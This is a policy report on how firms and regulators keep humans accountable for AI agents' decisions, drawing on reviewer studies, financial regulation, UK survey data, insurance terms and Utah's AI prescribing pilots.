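With agents, the reviewer may face dozens of small approvals instead of one big one. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the permission requests it showed them. Most of those requests may just have been harmless, but the high rate suggests that a click on "approve" carries little information.

In an earlier Anthropic study of the same product, from February 2026, new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which is roughly the OCC's distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. These figures don't measure how many mistakes users caught,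 and programmers can run the code to see whether it works, while a loan officer has no such test for a loan refusal.

### Where oversight has worked

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a software fault gave them miscalculated scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) compared the scores the workers saw with the correct ones, and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. This was true even though the workers didn't know about the fault, and even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation.

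These workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so their judgement didn't depend on the score. They had real discretion and had done the job before the software was introduced. An officer who sees only the agent's summary of the woman's bank statements has no comparable way to notice that the agent misread them.

It can also help to have reviewers make their own decision before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and other designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants most disliked the designs that worked best, so a firm that chooses its review screen by staff preference may pick a less effective one.

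Rare errors are especially hard to catch. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reviewers of a reliable AI agent are in a similar position to the second case, because few of the decisions they check contain errors. Airports deal with this problem by having X-ray software insert fictional weapons into images of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they catch. The Dutch regulator suggests planting errors for reviewers of AI decisions too, and giving them some cases without the AI's output.

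### Does oversight protect the wrong party?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules that require human oversight can do harm. In a 2022 article he examined 41 such policies and argued that they depend on oversight that the evidence shows people mostly can't provide. The rules still reassure people, so an agency that would hesitate to let a dubious algorithm decide who gets benefits will adopt it if an official signs off on each case. When the algorithm gets a case wrong, the vendor can say its product only provided advice, and the agency can say the official should have noticed the mistake.

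Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review that case and approve or reject it before the system could be used.

His premise is a little too pessimistic, since Allegheny County's staff did catch bad scores. The example still fits his remedy quite well, because those staff would have passed the test he proposes, while a bank whose officers confirm everything would fail it. Private firms pose a harder problem because they don't need public approval to buy software. The nearest equivalent for the car lender would be a supervisor who asks to see test results before accepting "an officer reviews every refusal" as a safeguard.

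The official may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, in a 2019 article, called a "moral crumple zone", a person in an automated system who protects it by taking the blame, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447, who had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

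The clearest case may be the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in its test cars and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

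The safety driver was partly to blame. Her phone was streaming a television show, and a camera in the car recorded her looking down just before the crash. Federal investigators primarily blamed her inattention, but they also faulted Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Uber had assigned her a task that people do badly, and it kept a detailed record of how she did it.

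Reviewers of AI decisions risk being blamed for working conditions their managers set. A log showing that a bank officer spent nine seconds on a file makes her look careless, unless the bank also has to produce its instruction to clear 400 files a day. The Dutch regulator wants firms to keep ultimate responsibility. It says reviewers shouldn't be punished for mistakes they make when overruling the system, but may still face consequences for wrong decisions, and it doesn't fully reconcile the two. A fair rule might be to judge officers by whether they did the review properly with the time and information they had, and to hold managers responsible for how much time and what information they gave them.

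### Can records show who really reviewed?

A useful record of a review includes what the officer saw, which documents she opened and for how long. It also includes her view of the case before she saw the agent's, her final decision and her reason for it. The bank should add how many cases it assigned her that day. If she works in the EU, the GDPR protects this information about her too.

No single number in such a record is reliable. The Dutch regulator treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation, and rightly, because an officer who never overrides may be asleep or may have an excellent agent. Suppose three officers each review 1,000 real recommendations, and the bank slips in 20 test files with planted errors:

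| Officer | Typical time per file | Real cases overridden | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 minutes | 2% | 16 of 20 |
| B | 9 seconds | 0.1% | 1 of 20 |
| C | 6 minutes | 2% | 1 of 20 |

Officer B is plainly rubber-stamping. Officers A and C look identical until the bank checks whether they caught the planted errors. Officer C may be leaving files open while he does something else, and overturning one in 50 so that his figures look healthy. Or he may be reading every page but not know what a forged payslip looks like. To find out which, the bank would have to talk to him, starting with his written reasons.

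All these measures become easier to game once staff know about them. Officers can leave a file open until enough time has passed and have a language model write a persuasive reason for each decision. A bank could ask officers for a fact that is in the original documents but not in the agent's summary. This is harder to fake, unless the officer gives the model the documents too. Planted errors stop working if colleagues warn each other or if the errors look artificial, so it is better to base them on mistakes the agent has actually made.

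Records can also discourage the human intervention they are meant to prove. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories, and advisers could formally change the result. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* says advisers often couldn't intervene effectively because of heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines. The Dutch regulator adds that the advisers' handbook said the system recorded every change. A trainer warned them that the ministry would check and that they would "have to explain themselves". The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found that advisers changed fewer than 1% of the results.

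Staff at the job centres took a risk when they disagreed with the system, but not when they agreed. A bank can avoid this by asking reviewers for a reason whether they confirm or override a decision, and by checking a random sample of confirmations as closely as it checks overrides. This slows each review and reduces the savings that led the bank to use an agent.

The bank has its own reason to inflate the figures if it needs to show a regulator that its officers are really involved. It can plant errors that anyone would spot, such as an applicant born in 1822, and report that the officers caught them all. It could also test its ten best officers and leave out the night shift. To make this harder, its internal auditors could choose the test files and the officers, or an examiner could bring files the bank has never seen.

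## Do these demands make firms keep accountable humans?

Employing reviewers and testing them honestly both cost money. If a bank's records can satisfy its supervisor, its auditor and a court, its managers may question why they still pay people to approve refusals. Some laws require a named person to be accountable, however good the records are. But most of these laws let that person answer for a process rather than for each decision, and let the firm choose how many decisions get human review.

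Legal texts can't show how many accountable people firms keep. The best figures on what firms do come from a detailed survey in UK finance. Most of the firms that answered use AI agents, but very few let them make important decisions alone. The figures don't show how many people watch the agents or how closely.

### Rules that require a named person

| Rule | Person | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
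| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 302 (US) | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Review the company's report and answer for its controls |
| Audit rules (UK and US) | Partner in charge of the audit | Decide on the opinion and review the most important work |
| Senior managers regime (UK) | Senior managers of financial firms | Answer for an area of the business |
| FINRA Rule 1220 (US) | Designers of trading algorithms and their supervisors | Pass an examination and direct the design, but not approve trades |
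| SB 1120 (California) | Doctor or other licensed clinician | Decide each denial of care on medical grounds |

#### Accounts and audits

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires each of a listed company's two top executives to certify, with every annual and quarterly report, that they have reviewed the report, that as far as they know it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. An AI agent could write every accounting entry without breaking this rule. Neither executive would have to look at any of the entries, but both would need grounds for believing that the controls over the agent work.

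Another section of the Act makes it a crime to sign a certificate knowing it is false, but that knowledge is hard to prove. The first chief executive prosecuted under it was Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Recovering executives' bonuses is easier. If misconduct leads a company to correct its accounts, the SEC can reclaim bonuses from the chief executive and finance chief, and a federal appeals court held in 2016 that the misconduct needn't be their own. It is doubtful that an agent's honest mistake could count as misconduct.

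Many executives protect themselves by asking the managers below them to sign similar certificates for their own departments. If agents take over most of a finance department's work, its head can still sign, but fewer staff will be able to vouch for any part of the work.

The audit partner has to be more closely involved in the work. UK law requires the partner to sign the audit report by name on the firm's behalf. In the US the firm signs, and since 2017 it has had to name the partner in a public filing. The international standard ISA 220 requires the partner to review the papers on significant judgements and to be involved enough in the audit to judge whether its conclusions are right. AI could do nearly all the testing, but the partner would still have to form the opinion.

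Neither country limits how many audits one partner may lead. India caps each auditor at 20 companies, not counting many smaller ones. Such a cap is unusual, but it is the most direct way to stop a firm from having one partner sign off on more and more automated work.

#### The UK's senior managers

Britain introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016, after the financial crisis, and later extended it to most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they must prove that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

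The case of TSB, a British bank, suggests what this could mean for AI. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't get into their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620, because he had relied on a supplier's assurance that the system was ready and hadn't done enough to check it.

Managers in charge of AI may often be in a similar position. In the latest survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, 81% of firms relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about outside AI systems, and only 24% said they understood those systems in depth. The figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

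In November 2026 the FCA published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for a system whether they build it or buy it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls would work in real time. It is less clear how much checking is enough. David Rundle, a partner at law firm BCLP, complained in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle: AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (2026) that the FCA's recent findings on good practice reveal little about what it expects.

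Personal responsibility of this kind probably increases the demand for records. Managers accused of failing to take reasonable steps will want test results, minutes and a list of the alerts they acted on. Good records protect these managers but can't replace them as the people accountable.

#### Half the burden

The regime also has a lower tier, under which firms must certify every year that staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. These staff include the people who approve the release of a trading algorithm and those who monitor whether it still complies with the rules.

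On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed to abolish this tier. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the 139,000 people affected perform about 261,000 certified functions, and that the FCA expects the whole package to save firms £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of what the regime costs them. Firms would still have to check that staff are competent. They could appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval, but those managers would keep the same personal duties. If Parliament passes the necessary bill, the changes should take effect in the second half of 2027.

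Many firms evidently saw little value in certification. The Treasury's consultation response, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), reports that several firms said the certificate had become a formality, and that firms with many certified staff described thousands of annual assessments with no clear benefit. A small minority thought certification reinforced accountability below senior managers. The FCA accepts that the reforms may leave it with less information and fewer ways to prevent problems. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings about the appointments that regulators would no longer approve.

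The reform would keep senior managers personally responsible but drop a formal check on the people nearest to the algorithms. That could work if senior managers respond by supervising those people more closely. It could also leave a manager answerable for an approval process in which the firm has not formally vouched for anyone between the manager and the algorithms.

#### Trading algorithms and medical denials

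Since January 2017, FINRA has required brokerage staff to pass an examination and register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares, or if they supervise that work day to day. They don't have to approve individual trades, and asking them to would be futile because algorithms can send orders faster than people can review them. In 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

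An AI agent that writes a trading strategy can't register or take the examination. The employee who directs the agent presumably counts as the designer, so a firm would need at least one registered person. The rule doesn't require the firm to hire a second, however many strategies its agents produce.

California is much stricter about medical care. Since January 2025, SB 1120 has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed physician or another clinician competent in the area must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history. Insurers can still let software approve care, so patients are entitled to a human decision only when their care might be denied, delayed or modified. Under a similar law for lenders, a loan officer would have had to make the decision to refuse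 the woman's car loan, but the bank could still have approved her neighbour's automatically.

SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna signed off on more than 300,000 denials over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after an algorithm flagged a mismatch between the test and the diagnosis. Cigna disputed the account. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes each. A doctor who signs off on batches of denials this way in California today is breaking the law, because he hasn't considered each patient's medical history, but the insurer would still have a licensed doctor's name on every denial.

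### How much do financial firms let AI do?

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 196 firms for Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for those 105. A firm could report more than one kind of agent:

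| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. The agents that refuse car loans in this report's running example would be rare in Britain. Some of the largest firms seem equally cautious about trading. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide what to buy or sell, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 凤凰网.

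The 2% figure makes agents sound more closely supervised than they are. Nearly half the firms had an agent that acts within predefined rules, and such an agent may never need anyone's approval to act. The rules could be as strict as those of the identity-check system that Guda and colleagues built, or as loose as a spending limit.

This may explain why another survey appears to contradict the British one. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, so about 58% of all the firms had agents with some autonomy. In the British survey, between 46% and 70% of firms had agents in at least one of the bottom three rows of the table, depending on how much the answers overlap. The two surveys may therefore have found similar practices and differ only in how they define autonomy.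 Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises a further global survey, which found that about 21% of financial firms had taken agents past the pilot stage. The law firm thinks these are mostly financial technology companies using products with regulatory rules built in.

Comparing the 2026 figure with the 2% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) doesn't show whether autonomy has changed. The 2024 figure is the share of AI uses that made decisions fully autonomously, while the 2026 figure, also 2%, is a share of firms and covers only agents. A firm with one autonomous agent and a firm with 500 count the same in the newer survey.

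In 2024, 84% of firms had a person accountable for their AI framework and 72% held executives accountable for AI use, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. By 2026, 94% of firms that completed the full survey had a firm-wide AI policy or something similar, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Executives at many firms may therefore be accountable for AI systems that their firms don't regularly check.

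These are firms' own descriptions in a survey run by their regulators, so a bank has an obvious reason to describe its agents as advisers. The regulators also don't treat the sample as representative. The caution could also have little to do with accountability. A bank might keep a trader in charge because a bad trade is expensive, or because it doesn't trust the agent yet, and it may hand over control once the agents improve. Some people in the industry already expect this, and told the Bank of England in February 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was becoming unworkable as AI spread through regulated firms (Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*).

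### Has anyone counted the overseers?

Evidence on staffing is much thinner, and most of it concerns the people who do the work rather than the people who answer for it. The broadest figures come from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5%.

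A firm could match those averages whether it had halved or doubled its number of reviewers. For example, replacing 50 loan officers with five engineers and 45 reviewers leaves the headcount unchanged. The paper is also from early 2026, and agents have become much more capable since.

In a 2025 survey by the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI-governance professionals, nearly all respondents said their organisations would need more AI-governance staff within a year. This is some evidence that AI creates oversight work. But people in a profession tend to think it needs more people, and organisations that need staff may not hire them. Governance staff also tend to write policies and assess systems, so a firm could hire several and still have nobody reading individual cases.

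After introducing an AI system to answer customers' calls, Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to cut 45 jobs. It reversed the decision in August 2025, admitting that it had misjudged whether it still needed the staff. They kept their jobs because there was still work for them to do, and no regulator had demanded an accountable human. Researchers who looked only at staff numbers could easily mistake a case like this for the effect of a legal duty.

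### What insurers will cover

Insurers could make firms keep human reviewers by refusing to pay claims without them, just as some refuse to cover a warehouse without sprinklers. Most of the insurance terms that became public in 2025 and early 2026 did not set this condition.

Some insurers excluded AI altogether. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for much of the US industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. These apply to general liability policies, which cover things like injury and property damage, so they matter little to a bank that refuses a loan. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI, which seems to include decisions that a person carefully reviewed. A firm with such a policy might still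 prevent some claims by having a person review decisions, but the review wouldn't restore its cover.

The exclusion could matter more to the accountable person than to the firm. UK rules already forbid insurance against the FCA's fines, but directors' policies often pay for lawyers. A senior manager who would have to fund her own defence has a strong reason to demand better controls, or to refuse the job.

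Other insurers sold cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays out when an AI system performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. This rewards a firm for measuring its system and keeping the results, whether or not anybody approves the output. If such policies become common, insurers will push firms towards better testing more than towards extra reviewers. It is too early to tell whether this will happen, because only a handful of these products exist and insurers seldom publish what they ask of individual customers.

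### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah can agree to relax its rules for a company that wants to test AI, in exchange for safeguards. It has made the number of human reviews an explicit condition and has set out in writing when that number falls.

Its earlier agreement, with Doctronic, lets AI renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes a phased pilot in which licensed professionals oversee the system, and rules out new prescriptions, controlled drugs and changes to treatment. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that people oversee the early renewals, after which the system is meant to run by itself unless it refers a case to them. Politico reported that Doctronic had also obtained malpractice insurance for its AI.

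In October 2026 the state went further. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. The doctor's part shrinks as the number of patients grows:

| Patients | What a physician does |
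|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

A doctor makes the decisions for the first 100 patients. After that, the role changes from what the OCC calls a "human in the loop" to a "human on the loop", and by the end a doctor is checking a process.

The early stages provide useful but limited evidence. If the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the state can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 without a mistake, the limit falls to about 0.6%. A bad reaction that affects one patient in 2,000 probably wouldn't appear. That seems acceptable for acne creams, since most of the harm is mild and patients can stop using them, but the same schedule would be reckless for a blood thinner.

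The amount of human review in the final stage depends on the size of the sample. Ten prescriptions a week is 5% of 200 but only 0.5% of 2,000. If the pilot grows and the sample doesn't, each doctor will answer for more patients even though the rule hasn't changed. The physician can do the later checks only if Nolla has kept what each patient told the system, so good records make it possible to use fewer doctors.

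### The cost of keeping records and the cost of reading them

The Utah schedule makes more sense next to the cost of a doctor's or loan officer's time. Suppose a bank's agents make 10,000 decisions a day, each takes 40 steps, and each step produces 5 kilobytes of records. The total is

10,000 × 40 × 5 KB = 2,000,000 KB, or about 2 GB a day

Keeping every day's records for seven years takes about 5,100 GB. Cloud storage costs roughly two cents per gigabyte a month, so the archive would cost about $100 a month. This assumes five kilobytes per step, which is only a page or two of text. An agent that rereads 40 pages of bank statements at every step might produce 200 kilobytes each time, which would raise the cost to about $4,000 a month. The engineering probably costs more than the storage, but most of that is a one-time cost for the bank.

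People are expensive by comparison. If officers read 1% of the cases at ten minutes each, they need

100 × 10 minutes = 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours a day

At $50 an hour, that is about $25,000 a month. The bank has three obvious ways to use its officers:

| What officers do | Time per case | Hours a day | Full-time officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every case | 10 minutes | 1,667 | 208 |
| Read a random 1% | 10 minutes | 17 | 2 |
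| Click "approve" on every case | 9 seconds | 25 | 3 |

Clicking through all 10,000 decisions a day takes staff about as long as reading 1% of them properly, but 10,000 human approvals look far better than 100 in a report to a regulator. A bank that needs a person's name on every refusal, and doesn't expect anyone to test the reviews, has a strong incentive to have staff click through every decision.

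The bank learns more by reading a sample, but this helps few applicants. If the agents get 3% of decisions wrong, they make 300 mistakes a day, and the sample will contain about three of them. The bank will learn its error rate within a few weeks and can fix a recurring fault, but about 297 people a day will still get the wrong answer. Sampling is enough for a senior manager who answers for the process, but it does very little for the woman with the car loan unless she complains and an officer then reads her case.

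Having people read everything may be feasible. If loan officers used to spend half an hour on each application, the bank needed 625 of them, so employing 208 reviewers would still cut staff by two-thirds. Whether the bank keeps those 208 depends on the mistakes they prevent. If the agents make 300 mistakes a day, the reviewers cost about $280 per mistake made and more per mistake caught. That could be worth paying for mortgages but would be hard to justify for $20 refunds.

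### Four ways it could go

The gap between what records can show and what outsiders demand could close in several ways. Firms could replace people with records, keep people as real decision-makers, or have fewer people sign for more decisions. Lawmakers and regulators could also relax the demands. The outcome may differ between a firm's payments and its loans, so the evidence need not favour only one of these.

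Records have replaced people for some routine work, such as most of the identity checks at the lender that Guda and colleagues describe. The British firms whose agents act within fixed rules may be doing something similar. However, none of the five personal-responsibility rules allows a record to replace the person, and it is hard to find a firm that removed its reviewers because its records had satisfied a regulator or court. The lender may simply have wanted faster checks.

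British firms mostly report that people remain the real decision-makers for trades, payments and customer outcomes. This is the best-supported description of high-stakes decisions in UK finance today, but nobody asked whether these people reject anything. The experiments on reviewers also give reason to doubt that a person who formally decides always does so in practice.

*Fewer people sign for more decisions.* Utah's pilot is designed to work this way, and Cigna's doctors appear to have worked this way without telling their patients. The cost calculation suggests that many firms will be tempted to do the same. But an acne pilot and a disputed case from 2022 are weak evidence of a general trend, and the calculation can't show what firms have done.

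*The demands are relaxed.* This is almost certainly under way. US bank examiners can't enforce SR 26-2, the EU has delayed its duties on high-risk AI, and Britain plans to end certification. The British reform came from a general drive to cut regulation for the sake of growth, not from a surrender to AI, and the Treasury's response gives the cost of the paperwork as its reason. Some rules have become stricter, as SB 1120 shows. On the whole, governments have loosened procedural duties but kept firms and the people who run them liable.

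A bank that faces fewer procedural duties but the same lawsuits might keep its reviewing officers because they prevent expensive mistakes, or it might dismiss them because no examiner will ask about them.

#### Evidence that would tell them apart

Surveys that ask whether a human is "in the loop" can't distinguish a real decision-maker from a person who signs everything. Two measurements would do much better if firms reported them together with the number of decisions, year by year:

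| Outcome | Reviewers' hours per 1,000 decisions | Planted errors that reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|
| Records replace people | Fall close to zero, and approvals disappear | Nobody is left to test |
| People stay as real decision-makers | Stay high enough to read each case | Most |
| Fewer people sign for more decisions | Fall, while a name stays on every decision | Few |
| The demands are relaxed | Fall soon after a rule changes, and not before | Could be many or few |

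Timing matters most for the last row. If the hours a bank spends on review fall steadily for three years and a rule changes midway through, the rule change probably did little to cause the decline.

Researchers will soon be able to test whether SB 1120 makes insurers keep doctors by comparing two kinds of health plan. The law generally doesn't reach plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law governs those, but the same insurers often administer both kinds. If SB 1120 works, an insurer should spend more clinicians' time per denial on its regulated Californian plans than on the self-funded ones. If the times are the same and very short, the law has added doctors' signatures without adding meaningful review.

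Another test will be possible in Britain in 2027, when certification is due to end. A researcher could count the people who approve trading algorithms at a group of firms now and again a year after the change. From December 2027, lenders in the EU will have to assign competent overseers to new credit-scoring systems but not to exempt older ones, so comparing the two at a bank that runs both would show what the duty adds. Each comparison needs figures from before the rule changes, which regulators are best placed to collect. The Bank of England and the FCA could start by asking firms how many decisions each reviewer handled last year and how many minutes they spent on them.
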